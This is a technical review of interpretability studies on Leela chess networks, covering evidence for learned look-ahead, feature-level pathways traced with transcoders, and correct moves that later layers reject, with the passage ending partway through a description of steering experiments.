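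Jenner and colleagues patched the output of each head in turn. Head 12 in layer 12 had a much larger average effect than any other. In 29.8 per cent of the puzzles, its largest weight was the one carrying information from the third move's target square to the first move's (from h4 to g6 in the example). The head thus carries information from a later move back to the one the network has to choose.

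They then set this single weight to zero. In more than 10 per cent of the puzzles, the log odds of the right move fell by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 18 per cent. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. General damage to the network cannot easily explain this, since the smaller intervention did more harm.

Still, the effect stayed below 1.5 in most puzzles, so this connection can't be the only way later moves influence the first. The connection also seems specific to sacrifices. In puzzles where the first and second moves land on different squares, removing the single weight had less effect than removing all the others.

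Other heads seem to help work out what a piece could do from its future square. Their weights closely match how a particular piece moves, so a rook head, for example, connects squares along ranks and files. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. To test their role, they took the heads for the piece that makes the third move and blocked them from carrying information away from its target square. In the example, this would mean blocking the rook heads at h4. They left only the connection back to d4, where the rook starts, so that the network could still represent the move but not what the rook would attack afterwards.

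Jenner and colleagues ran this test only on puzzles whose line continues beyond the third move, so that there were consequences to work out. The log odds of the right move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking information from a random square, had little effect. The network therefore depends on a particular combination of square and type of movement, as one would expect if it were working out the results of the third move. But the researchers acknowledge that these heads probably also have many simpler uses, and that other heads may take part in look-ahead.

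### Predicting the third move with a probe

The experiments with patching and heads show where important information is, but not whether it identifies the third move. Jenner and colleagues therefore trained a probe to predict that move's target square. It gives each square y a score:

score(y) = (U·h(y)) · (V·h(t))

Here t is the target square of the first move, which the probe takes from the network's policy, and h(y) and h(t) are the activations at squares y and t. U and V are learned matrices that reduce each list of 768 activations to 32 numbers. The probe multiplies the two short lists number by number and adds up the results to get a score (the paper's formula also adds a constant), then converts the scores into probabilities. An attention head computes its weights in much the same way. A second probe of the same form predicts which square the piece will come from.

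The researchers trained the probes on 70 per cent of the puzzles and tested them on the rest. The probe for the target square was most accurate after layer 12, at 92 per cent. A probe trained on a network with random parameters reached 15 per cent, and a random guess among 64 squares would be right less than 2 per cent of the time. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from what the network learned. But the puzzles all have one clear continuation, so the probe may not predict the third move as accurately in ordinary positions.

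The probe result also doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. Jenner told Filan that subtracting the probe's direction from the activations often made the network play worse, but that random changes did similar harm. He also had no result in which adding a direction made the network choose a different move. The case for look-ahead therefore depends on combining the probe and the interventions. The probe clearly concerns future moves but shows only correlation, while the interventions show cause and effect but need more interpretation.

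### Longer lines

Jenner and colleagues looked only as far as the third move. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, ran similar experiments on the same network for the fifth and seventh moves, and writes that the network can process information "up to seven moves ahead". Moves here are again plies, counted from the move the network is about to choose, so the seventh is the solver's fourth move.

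Cruz grouped the puzzles by their moves' target squares, numbering the squares in the order they first appear. The example puzzle belongs to group 112, because Ng6 and the pawn capture land on the same square and Rh4 lands on another. In group 123, all three moves land on different squares. For puzzles with five moves, the effect of patching the fifth move's target square depended strongly on the group.

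| Group | The third, fourth and fifth moves | Effect of patching the fifth move's square |
|---|---|---|
| 11223 | The opponent captures the piece that has just moved, and the solver plays elsewhere | Strong |
| 11234 | All three land on different squares | Moderate |
| 11233 | The solver captures the piece that the opponent has just moved | Weak |

The effects for the third move's square followed the same order, strongest in group 112 and weakest in group 122. Cruz infers that the network applies similar mechanisms at different distances. The repeated order is some evidence against the network having memorized a separate pattern for every combination, since there is no obvious reason why separate patterns would follow the same order twice.

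Other results suggest more specialised mechanisms. The head that Jenner and colleagues identified was the most important one in group 112, but no head had a strong effect in groups 122 and 123. Their head also mattered more in lines that end in mate, while a different head in the same layer mattered more in lines that do not. A statement about how the network looks ahead may therefore be true only for some kinds of tactics.

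The evidence for look-ahead to the seventh move is thin. It comes from about 2,200 puzzles, and Cruz had to relax the filters to get them. The weak network could now give the first move a probability of up to 20 per cent, and there was no condition on how obvious the opponent's reply was. Leela's network had to give at least 50 per cent to each of the first three moves, but the listed conditions don't mention the fifth or seventh. The selection therefore didn't guarantee that the network would find those moves even when it reached them. In the group that Cruz examined most closely, where only the first two moves share a square, patching the seventh move's square had a small effect, and a probe for that square did only slightly better than one on a random network. Cruz describes the seventh move as near the limit of the network's look-ahead. The evidence for the third move is much stronger,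 and the strength of the evidence for the fifth depends on the type of puzzle.

Cruz could decode the opponent's moves from the activations with probes, but patching those moves' target squares had no significant direct effect in any group where they were distinct from the solver's. The network therefore encodes the opponent's moves, but nobody has shown that it uses them. This is odd if the network looks ahead, because a line works only if the opponent replies as the player expects. Jenner and colleagues also found little effect for the second move, the opponent's reply. They suggest that the reply may be too obvious in their puzzles, or that suppressing it has little effect because the first move is no worse if the opponent misses the best reply.

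### More than one line

Cruz looked for signs of search in positions where the network's probabilities were split between two lines. The network had to assign at least 30 per cent to each of two first moves and at least 70 per cent to each move that followed. The first and third moves of the two lines had to land on four different squares, and the main line could not end in mate. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles qualified, and the groups in the published plots contain between 36 and 111 puzzles.

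When Cruz patched the square of the third move in one line, damaging the network's information about how that line continues, the network often gave higher odds to the first move of the other line. This suggests that it represents the continuations of both lines.

This doesn't show that the network compares the two lines, however. The probabilities of all legal moves have to add up to 1, so anything that lowers the score of one move raises the probability of the rest. The same shift would occur if the network processed each line separately until it converted the scores to probabilities. The main look-ahead head seemed to treat the two lines independently, and *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found largely parallel pathways for different candidate moves in a newer Leela network.

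Jenner described to Filan an experiment that comes closer to a test of search. He and his colleagues used positions in which two different first moves lead to a similar mate. When they intervened on one of the moves, the network's evaluation stayed high. When they intervened on both, it dropped by more than the two separate effects would suggest, as one would expect if the network took the better of the two lines. But they tried this on only a few puzzles they had set up themselves, and left it out of the paper because they couldn't easily find enough suitable positions.

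Cruz concedes that his experiments can't definitively separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

### The case for multi-move patterns

In *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a LessWrong post from September 2024, the user p.b. argues that pattern matching could account for all the findings of Jenner and colleagues. The user had already described the idea in the discussion of Jenner's post. A network may first learn that Ng6 is often good when the king is on h8, a white piece controls g8 and a rook can reach the h-file, and then learn the exceptions with further training. For instance, the sacrifice fails if a black knight on g2 guards h4, or if a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the check.

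Such a multi-move pattern includes the condition that the rook can use h4. The network would therefore need information about h4, some head would have to carry it to g6, and a probe could learn to read it. Jenner and colleagues reported these results. According to p.b., a general procedure and a learned pattern differ in how the network got the information. If no training game had contained the bishop's block, a general procedure would still find it by playing through Ng6, the capture and Rh4, but a learned pattern would miss it.

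To test this, p.b. used composed chess problems, which are somewhat unlike the positions in Leela's training. p.b. gathered 193,704 problems from the website of the German problem society Schwalbe, then removed those with invented rules and checked the solutions with Stockfish, which left 54,424. Many of these had several winning moves, and the challenge was to find the fastest mate, which Leela isn't trained to do. Excluding these left 1,895 problems with a single winning move, including 1,274 mates in fewer than ten of White's moves.

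Leela's network chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the mates. It solved long mates more often than short ones, although the long ones should have been harder if it had found the moves by calculating to the end. Its estimate of White's chance of winning averaged about 40 per cent in the mates it solved, however long they were, and about 30 per cent in those it failed. The estimate also followed the material count. Where White was far enough behind, the average fell to zero, even though the network had picked the winning move.

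The winning estimates are the strongest part of this evidence. A network that had found a forced mate should put White's chances near 100 per cent, so in most of these problems it probably picked the first move without finding the mate. This inference could be wrong if the policy used a line of play that never reached the value output, but that is less likely because patching affected both outputs in similar ways on the puzzles of Jenner and colleagues.

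The comparison by length is weaker because, as p.b. notes, composers of short problems have few moves in which to be ingenious, so they probably choose more surprising first moves. Short mates may therefore be harder for a network even if it does look ahead.

One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that the problems were probably too hard. Leela's network might often get the first move right partly by luck, because the move looks natural. The weak-network filter was meant to exclude such cases, so that a correct first move would be evidence that the full network had noticed the tactic. p.b. answered that this kind of filter is open to the opposite objection, that the researcher has selected the puzzles on which networks do badly.

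The post and the 2024 paper disagree less than their titles suggest. The post concludes that search, in the sense of deliberately going through possible outcomes, is not a substantial part of how Leela's network solves puzzles, but allows that look-ahead may occasionally contribute. The 2024 paper claims only that the network represents and uses later moves of a single line in some positions. In a reply, the paper's author calls it plausible that look-ahead accounts for only a small part of Leela's strength.

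The argument about multi-move patterns offers another explanation for the look-ahead results themselves. Whether it contradicts them depends on what counts as look-ahead. A network that recognizes a pattern including the rook's coming move to h4 represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. This fits the paper's broad definition of look-ahead, though p.b. would not call it that.

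The disagreement is about how general the mechanism is. Jenner sees a continuous range, from a network that might recognise a blocked rook mate only on h4, to one that recognises it anywhere on the h-file, then on every file, and finally for every piece that can give mate. He guesses that Leela is somewhere in the middle. The head that works across many puzzles and the order that Cruz found at two distances suggest that the mechanism is more general than a list of positions. But neither study tested a type of combination that was missing from the training games.

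p.b. proposed an experiment that would do so. A network would learn both to choose moves and to predict forced mates, but the mate lessons would leave out one tactical theme. If the network followed lines of play, it should still recognise those mates, because it could predict the moves that lead to them. Jenner expected it to succeed for a narrow theme and was less sure about a broad one. He also pointed out that success might only mean that the two tasks share most of their computation.

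### Selected positions and an unknown algorithm

The positions in which researchers have found look-ahead are rare. Tactical puzzles are already unusual, and Jenner and colleagues used only 2.5 per cent of their puzzles. In the discussion of his post, Jenner wrote that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, though he had only anecdotal evidence. He added that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions. In the interview, he guessed that some look-ahead always takes place but has little influence when simpler heuristics already give the right move.

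The algorithm also remains unknown, even for the selected puzzles. The network might start from the mate on h4 and look for a move that makes it possible, or it might start from candidate moves such as Ng6 and judge each by its best continuation. In both cases h4 would be important and information would have to pass from there to g6, so the experiments don't distinguish between the two. They support the explanation that the network's preference for Ng6 depends on information about the rook's future square, but not the claim that the network first identifies the sacrifice and then checks that it leads to mate.

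## Tracing a single move through the network's features

Patching can show that Leela's network depends on information at h4 when it chooses Ng6, but not how it uses that information. To find out more, Lin and colleagues divided the network's computation into small units called features. They worked with BT4, a newer and stronger Leela network than the one in the look-ahead studies. BT4 is a transformer with 15 layers, 32 attention heads per layer and 1,024 activations per square. They studied its policy without search, and the policy alone beat a player rated above 2100 in all five games.

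### From neurons to features

In each layer of a transformer, a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) follows the attention heads and processes each square separately. Many of the MLP's units, called neurons, are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more things than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each. Suppose a pin activates neurons 1 and 2, while an open file activates neurons 1 and 3. Neuron 1 is then active in both cases, and only the combination shows which one is present.

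A transcoder is meant to separate such combinations. It is a much wider substitute for the MLP that learns to produce the same output from the same input, while using only a few of its units at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders to trace computations in language models. The version for BT4 has two equations:

z = TopK(W_E · x + b_E)

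ŷ = W_D · z + b_D

Here x is the MLP's input at one square. The first equation scores each of 16,384 features, keeps the 30 highest scores and sets the rest to zero. The scores that remain are the features' activations, z. In the second equation, each active feature adds a fixed direction (its column of W_D) to the output, in proportion to its activation. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to bring ŷ close to the MLP's real output.

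For example, if three features score the input x = (2, 1) by its first number, its second number and their sum, the scores are 2, 1 and 3. Keeping only the highest score and setting the others to zero gives z = (0, 0, 3). If the third feature's direction is (0.5, −1), the output is 3 × (0.5, −1) = (1.5, −3), leaving out the constants.

Attention heads have a similar problem to neurons, since one head may do several unrelated jobs and several heads may share one job. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a sparse substitute for attention, called Lorsa, and tests it on language models. In BT4, Lorsa replaces the 32 heads of a layer with 16,384 simpler ones, of which 30 are active on any square. Each simpler head selects squares to draw on much as an ordinary head does, but it carries only a single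 number, which it adds to the receiving square in one fixed direction. That number is a sum of contributions from individual squares, so it can be traced back to them. For example, a head active on h7 might get most of its activation from a bishop on d3.

Lin and colleagues count these simple heads as features too, so BT4 has 491,520 features (16,384 of each type in each of 15 layers).

### Checking what a feature responds to

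Training does not assign meanings to features, so Lin and colleagues looked at the squares where a feature was most active and guessed what those squares had in common. For each of 21 features, they list a rule that a program can check on other positions.

One feature seems to respond to enemy pieces that a pawn can capture. When the feature is active on a square, a pawn can capture the piece there 97.0 per cent of the time (precision). The feature is active on 86.6 per cent of the pieces that a pawn can capture (recall).

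| Label of the feature | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy piece that a pawn can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| Square that the player's bishop can reach | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| Square where the player's queen or rook gives mate | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| Square that an enemy rook defends along a rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| The player's rook or queen, lost because of a check | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| Starting square of the network's preferred move | 88.0% | 1.7% |

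Several features are active in only a small share of the cases that fit their label. Lin and colleagues think their labels are too coarse, because the network may divide one human concept among several more specific features. This is plausible, but it means the labels are incomplete. The last feature in the table is active on fewer than 2 per cent of the starting squares, and the label isn't enough to tell what sets those moves apart.

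A rule can also be weaker than the label it tests. For the feature labelled as mate by a queen or rook, the rule only checks whether the piece could give check on that square, yet more than a third of the activations fail even this test. Some of these failures may be weak activations, since a feature counts as active once it exceeds 10 per cent of its maximum.

Three chess players, rated above 2100, 2000 and 1000, also scored features and neurons from 1 to 5 for how consistent their activations were. The average was 4.15 for transcoder features, 3.73 for Lorsa features and 2.05 for neurons. The players did not see which squares the Lorsa features drew on, which may have lowered the Lorsa score. There were only three raters, but the gap between features and neurons is large. The ratings show that people can find a pattern in a feature's activations, but they do not show whether the feature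 matters for a move.

### Building a pathway

To find out which features matter, Lin and colleagues remove them one at a time. They subtract a feature's contribution (its activation times its direction) from the network's activations at that square and layer, and let the rest of the original network run. For a move m,

effect of a feature = P(m) without the feature − P(m) with it

They then build what they call a reasoning pathway for the move:

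1. List all the features that are active in the position.
2. Remove each one in turn and measure its effect on the move's probability.
3. Keep the features with the largest effects (200 in their main case).
4. Remove each of these again and measure how much the activations of later features change.
5. Draw a link wherever the change exceeds 10 per cent of the later feature's activation.

With 30 features of each type per square and layer, a single position has up to 57,600 activations, so the pathway keeps only a tiny fraction of them. The diagram also groups related features by meaning to make it readable.

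Like any test that removes one part at a time, this method can miss features that back each other up.

### A mate in one that ranks second

In the main case, White has a queen on h3, a bishop on d3 and pawns on f6 and g2. Black has a rook on f7, a knight on g7 and a pawn on h7. White can checkmate at once by taking the h7 pawn with the queen (Qxh7). The bishop protects the queen there, and the knight on g7 blocks the rook's defence of h7.

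BT4 gives the mate a probability of only 28.8 per cent. It gives 35.8 per cent to fxg7, in which the pawn takes the knight, and 26.1 per cent to another capture by the queen, Qxd7. Such errors are rare, as BT4 found the right move in 99.6 per cent of 20,000 mate-in-one puzzles. This one is an error of the policy. With search, the engine would almost certainly play the mate, because it would visit a move with a prior of 28.8 per cent early on and the rules would then show that the game is over.

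Lin and colleagues first examined how the bishop's support reaches h7. Three Lorsa features in different layers are active on h7 and draw on the bishop's square, d3. Blocking the connection from d3 to h7 in all three lowered the probability of the mate from 28.8 to about 23.4 per cent. The drop is direct evidence that the policy uses the bishop's control of h7, although most of the probability remains.

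The researchers suggest that other layers contain features with the same function. When they subtracted twice the contribution of each of the three features, the probability fell to 0.7 per cent. Subtracting a contribution once removes it and subtracting it twice reverses it, so the drop shows that these feature directions can control the move, but it doesn't show that the bishop normally contributes that much.

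The second finding concerns Black's rook and a first-layer feature labelled as an enemy rook's defence along a rank. The feature is active on the knight's square, g7, but not on h7. Lin and colleagues copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there. The probability of the mate fell to 9.3 per cent, and several later features for queen attacks on h7 weakened or dropped to zero. The network therefore responds to this signal as it should if h7 were defended.

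However, the signal's meaning is somewhat uncertain. The rule listed for this feature refers to an enemy knight instead of the expected rook. If that is not a mistake, the feature may be inactive on h7 only because a pawn stands there.

Finally, Lin and colleagues traced the error to White's own pawn on g2, which has no part in the mate. They removed the pawn from the board and, in a separate experiment, kept the pawn but removed a first-layer feature that marks it.

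| Move | Original position | Without the g2 pawn | Without the pawn's feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qxh7 (mate) | 28.8% | 91.7% | 90.6% |
| fxg7 | 35.8% | 0.26% | 1.20% |
| Qxd7 | 26.1% | 0.61% | 0.28% |

The two experiments agree closely, as expected, because removing the network's first record of a pawn is almost the same as removing the pawn. It is harder to explain why the pawn matters. The pawn protects the queen on h3 and shields White's king. Lin and colleagues argue that BT4 overrates this security and therefore becomes less sensitive to an immediate win. They call this "defensive fixation".

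They tested two parts of this explanation. Removing the pawn's feature weakened a later feature for queen exchanges by 37 per cent, which they interpret as the queen no longer appearing protected. Directly suppressing the exchange feature raised the probability of Qxh7 by 3.6 percentage points and of Qxd7 by 2.0. Removing the pawn's feature also shifted a feature for enemy checks from g2 to g7. Copying the check feature's activation to g7 in the original position lowered the probability of fxg7 from 35.8 to 32.6 per cent.

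Both effects go in the predicted direction, but they are small compared with the mate's gain of about 62 points. The explanation also doesn't fit Qxd7. If BT4 rated queen moves higher because the queen no longer seemed protected, Qxd7 should have gained too. Instead, its logit fell from 1.95 to −2.24 when the researchers removed the pawn's feature, so Qxh7's gain doesn't fully explain why Qxd7 lost probability. The pawn clearly influences the error strongly, but the experiments don't establish that defensive fixation is the reason. One position also can't show whether the network systematically rejects correct moves, which Sandmann and colleagues studied in the older Leela network.

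### How separate the pathways are

Lin and colleagues also compared the pathways for the policy's two most likely moves across many positions. They took the 100 most influential features for each move and divided the number of shared features by the number of distinct features in the two sets combined. If 13 features are shared, for example, the overlap is 13/187, or about 7 per cent.

| Positions | Average overlap | Approximate number shared, out of 100 |
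|---|---|---|
| All | 7.05% | 13 |
| First move leads by at least 80 points | 1.63% | 3 |
| First move leads by at most 20 points | 8.39% | 15 |
| Both moves start from the same square | 13.7% | 24 |
| Features chosen at random | 0.17% | Less than 1 |

The causal links show a similar separation. When the first move led by at least 80 points, removing a feature changed later features in the same pathway by 67.1 per cent on average, but those in the other move's pathway by only 1.8 per cent. So BT4 seems to compute the scores of different moves largely in parallel.

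The figures for these clear-cut positions should be read with some caution. If one move leads by 80 percentage points, the other has a probability of at most 10 per cent. Lin and colleagues prefer to draw pathways for moves above 25 per cent, because pathways for less likely moves are noisier. Noise in the choice of the 100 features would also reduce the overlap.

In deeper layers, the influential features are concentrated on the squares where the move starts and ends, at least partly because the network is designed to score a move from those two squares.

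### Earlier features and attention maps

Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, had already looked for features of Leela's plans. A sparse autoencoder also breaks activations into a few active features, but it reconstructs the activations themselves instead of imitating a layer's computation. Poupart combined the activations for a position with those for a later position, either on a line Leela's network prefers or on a worse one. Training encouraged one group of features to stay the same for both lines and another to differ, in the hope that the second would capture what distinguishes the better plan.

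The results were weak. On a measure that combines precision and recall, a probe trying to distinguish better lines from worse ones scored 0.566 with the second group of features and 0.537 with the first. Guessing would score about 0.5. The paper's text states that the first group did better, but its table shows the opposite. Some features responded only to one square, such as a1, or to a single line of play. Poupart acknowledges hand-picking the examples of meaningful features, such as one for threats by a rook. The method separated some readable patterns from the activations, but there is little evidence that these patterns represent plans.

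Attention maps are easier to obtain because they need no additional training. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the design behind recent Leela networks and Maia-3. Attention in this design has a content component, which compares the activations of two squares, and a geometric component, which adds weights computed from the whole board. The researchers used 30,000 positions from human games to measure how similar Maia-3's weights were from one position or square to another.

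| Comparison | Geometric component | Content component |
|---|---|---|
| Same square in different positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Different squares in the same position | 0.005 | 0.816 |

These correlations suggest that the geometric component mostly depends on where a square is, while the content component depends on the current chess position and highlights much the same squares from everywhere on the board. In one example, the content component highlights important pieces and the geometric component highlights squares a rook's move from c1. Together they direct White's rook on c1 to a pinned knight on c5.

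The geometric component can still change during the game. One head in a Leela network follows many kinds of piece movement in the opening but mainly king moves in the endgame. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) found that most heads are more rigid and follow one piece's movement even when that piece is no longer on the board. A map that highlights diagonals is therefore not evidence that a bishop influenced the move. Attention maps show which squares a head connects, but not what information it carries or whether that information affects the choice of move. Monroe and colleagues call their interpretation results preliminary.

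### Reconstruction error, selected cases and human labels

A pathway can only include computation that the replacement layers have captured. Lin and colleagues report that every transcoder and Lorsa layer reproduces more than 60 per cent of the variation in the original output. The fit is worst for attention in the middle layers, where much of the exchange between squares may take place. The researchers remove features from the original network, so the computation these layers miss still affects the moves but can't appear in the diagram.

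Dunefsky and colleagues used a more demanding test for language models. They replaced the MLP with the transcoder and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. A chess version could measure how often the policy still chooses the same move. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of the human-imitating network Maia-2, notes that a small reconstruction error doesn't show whether features capture chess structure, so it also compares them with 93 labelled concepts.

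The detailed evidence for pathways comes from selected positions. Besides the missed mate, Lin and colleagues describe four cases. One is the Ng6 puzzle, where features for a rook attack on h4 contribute to the sacrifice, which is consistent with the look-ahead heads that Jenner and colleagues identified. In another, BT4 finds a knight sacrifice that a strong player might miss, and the pathway includes several sensible reasons for it. These cases show that a pathway can be readable, but they don't establish how often pathways are.

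Monroe and colleagues, who trained a transcoder on Maia-3, selected features more fairly. They planned to describe the first 20 features from each of two layers, which is close to a random sample because the order of features is arbitrary. Of the 38 descriptions they print, six are "not interpretable". But they chose these two layers partly because they seemed easiest to interpret in early tests, so features in other layers may be harder to interpret.

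People supply the labels, so a label can fit the first examples and still be wrong. Litman's post *fork around and find out part 3 interpreting the knight* describes such a case in Maia-3. One attention head had looked like a fork detector because removing it lowered the logit of knight forks by 2.78 on average, while removing any other head in its layer changed that logit by at most 0.14. But removing it hardly affected pawn forks, and raised the logit of bad, quiet knight moves by 0.78. The head seems to evaluate knight moves in general, and its most distinctive effect is to suppress pointless ones.

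The first experiment correctly measured the effect on knight forks, but the label was wrong because the researcher had tested only them. The rules for BT4's features reduce this risk, since they check activations across many positions, but they don't check how a feature affects the choice of move. Testing the pawn explanation for the missed mate would require removing the pawn's feature in many other positions, including some where the pawn protects nothing.

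## Correct moves the network finds and then rejects

Sandmann and colleagues report thousands of positions where a 15-layer Leela network seems to look ahead, find the right move and still output another one. Jenner and colleagues had already tested the same network for look-ahead. Sandmann and colleagues mostly studied the policy without search, but they also tested whether search corrects the error.

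### Reading a move from an unfinished computation

Researchers have used a technique called the logit lens to see which move the network favours partway through its computation. Each layer of a transformer adds its results to the same lists of activations, and the last part of the network, the policy head, turns the final lists into move probabilities. The logit lens gives the policy head the activations from an earlier layer instead of the final ones. The post *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork* applies this technique to Maia-3.

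Suppose a simplified network has three layers and chooses between a sacrifice and a retreat. The first layer adds 2 to the score of the sacrifice, the second adds 1 to both scores, and the third subtracts 3 from the sacrifice and adds 2 to the retreat. The network ends with 0 for the sacrifice and 3 for the retreat, so it plays the retreat. Reading the scores after the second layer gives 3 for the sacrifice and 1 for the retreat, so the sacrifice was ahead until the third layer.

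Leela's network needs an adapted lens because its layers also rescale the activations, and the policy head was trained on activations that had gone through every rescaling. To read layer 8, for example, Sandmann and colleagues run the network normally up to that layer, then set the attention and MLP outputs of all later layers to zero but keep the later rescalings. Some other versions of the lens train a small decoder for each layer to reproduce the network's final output. Such a decoder would tend to hide disagreements between a middle layer and the final one, which Sandmann and colleagues were looking for.

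### Playing strength by layer

In *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, the first version of the same paper, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) asked whether the network improves its moves gradually from layer to layer. They read a policy from each layer and had it play as a separate player. In the current version's tournament, every pair of players played each of 200 openings twice, swapping colours. The policies also played other bots on Lichess.

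| Policy read from | Tournament rating | Lichess rapid rating |
|---|---|---|
| Input, before the first layer | 351 | 492 |
| Layer 0 | 609 | 617 |
| Layer 5 | 993 | 871 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 | 1008 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 | 1072 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 | 1324 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 | 1637 |
| Layer 14 (the full network) | 2268 | 2237 |

The policy improves quickly over the first few layers, hardly at all from layer 5 to layer 10, and then sharply. The last layer alone adds about 600 Elo points in the tournament, which corresponds to an expected score of about 97 per cent against the policy from the layer before. Its changes to the policy must therefore be improvements on the whole.

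### A mate that disappears

In one puzzle, Black can force mate in two by sacrificing the queen on f1 (Qxf1+). The table shows how the probabilities of this move and three other queen moves change from layer to layer.

| Policy read from | Qxf1+ (forces mate) | Qxh2+ | Qc8 | Qd7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Layer 0 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Layer 5 | 66.5% | 23.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
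| Layer 10 | 59.3% | 25.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Layer 12 | 88.3% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Layer 13 | 30.6% | 3.1% | 2.4% | 7.4% |
| Layer 14 (final policy) | 5.8% | 0.2% | 37.0% | 24.7% |

At layer 0, the four possible queen captures share 98 per cent of the probability. This layer may simply favour captures by the queen, so the early lead of Qxf1+ is probably not a sign of calculation. By layer 12, the policy clearly separates the mating capture from the other three, which share about 6 per cent. Two layers later, the network favours retreating the queen to c8 or d7. Stockfish puts Black almost five pawns behind after either retreat.

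The last layers can also restore a correct move that the network had rejected. In another puzzle, a winning knight sacrifice first took the lead at layer 6. It lost the lead to a bad queen check at layers 9 and 10 and to a rook move at layer 12, but the final policy gave it a probability of 88 per cent.

### Forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if its correct first move ranks first at some intermediate layer but not in the final policy. They searched the Lichess collection with weak-network filters similar to those of Jenner and colleagues. They also required the full network to give each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50 per cent once the position for that move was reached. These filters left 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 that the network solves.

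The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, meaning that the solver's material falls below its starting value at some point in the line. The line ends in mate in 45.6 per cent of the puzzles, and the network replaces the solution with a quiet move in 68.3 per cent.

These puzzles were selected, so their number isn't a measure of how common the error is. In a more general sample of 10,000 puzzles, the network solved 88.6 per cent. The paper's other figures for this sample imply that about 450 were forgotten, roughly two fifths of the failures. Forgotten puzzles also turned up in each of four other Leela networks.

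When Sandmann and colleagues compared positions one move later, the network's value output favoured the one after the correct move in 97.0 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. Before that move is played, however, it gives the solver an average winning chance of only 21.6 per cent, compared with 75.6 per cent afterwards. In the mate in two, the estimate rises from 1.4 to 99.8 per cent.

The low estimates fit how the value is trained. It learns to predict the results of games in which the network helps choose the moves, so it should roughly satisfy

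value of a position ≈ Σ P(m) · value after m, summed over all legal moves m

where P(m) is the policy's probability for the move and both values are from the solver's point of view. For the forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives an average winning chance of 23.0 per cent, close to the 21.6 per cent that the network outputs. The value is low before the move because the policy is unlikely to play the move that wins.

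### Testing for look-ahead again

The network might fail these puzzles because its look-ahead fails. To check this, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the patching, attention and probe experiments from the earlier look-ahead study. The results resembled those on solved puzzles, though the interventions had smaller effects. A probe predicted the square of the solver's next move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent on solved puzzles. They also tested four other attention heads that Cruz had linked to look-ahead. On the forgotten puzzles, two gave results similar to the main look-ahead head's, and the other two had no visible effect.

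A network may show signs of look-ahead in a puzzle even if look-ahead isn't why it ranks the correct move first. To test whether look-ahead was the reason, the researchers used 2,068 puzzles in which patching had indicated look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at layer 13. They cut the connection that carries information from the later move's square to the first move's square, then counted how often the correct move lost first place.

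| Connections cut | Correct move loses first place |
|---|---|
| The look-ahead connection in head 12 of layer 12 | 29.9% |
| All 4,095 other connections in that head | 9.8% |
| Only the strongest other connection in that head | 5.8% |
| The look-ahead connections in that head and in head 3 of layer 13 | 44.4% |
| The strongest other connection in each of these two heads | 7.5% |

This is good evidence that the intermediate solution often depends on look-ahead. Information may also reach the first move's square by other routes, so the true share could be higher than 44.4 per cent. But in more than half of these puzzles, the correct move still ranked first with both connections cut, and the experiment doesn't show why.

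The test also leaves out most of the forgotten puzzles, because the correct move still ranked first at layer 13 in only 43.7 per cent of the full set. In the rest, it had already fallen from first place by then, so the last layer can't be the only place where correct moves drop in rank.

### A shift towards cautious play

Sandmann and colleagues argue that "safety priors" override the correct moves. They use "safety" to mean only cautious chess, such as protecting one's own king and reducing the opponent's threats. A "prior" here is a general tendency learned in training, not the starting probability that the policy assigns to a move in the search.

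To measure caution, they took four concepts from Stockfish 8's evaluation: the player's own king safety, the opponent's threats, the player's own threats and the vulnerability of the opponent's king. They calculated each layer's preference for a concept c as

preference = Σ P(m) · [c after m − c before m]

with P(m) read from that layer by the logit lens. For example, suppose a sacrifice lowers the player's king-safety score by 20 centipawns and a quiet move raises it by 10. A layer that gives these moves probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 has a preference of −14. A layer that gives them 0.1 and 0.9 has a preference of +7.

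Across 10,000 positions from games between chess engines, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. Later layers increasingly favoured moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. This general trend fits the forgotten puzzles, but it doesn't establish why the network rejected a particular move.

### Steering against caution

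To test whether caution causes the errors, Sandmann and colleagues altered the activations and checked whether the network solved more puzzles:

1. They chose a concept and a layer, and calculated which small change to the layer's activations would most increase the full network's preference for that concept.
2. They averaged this change over 10,000 ordinary positions and all 64 squares, which gave a single direction of 768 numbers.
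3. In each puzzle, they added a multiple of the direction to the activations of every square and let the remaining layers finish.

In symbols,

new activations = old activations + α · s · d

where d is the direction with its length set to 1, s is the average length of the activations at that layer, and α is the strength. They tried strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. A negative α makes the network care less about the concept.

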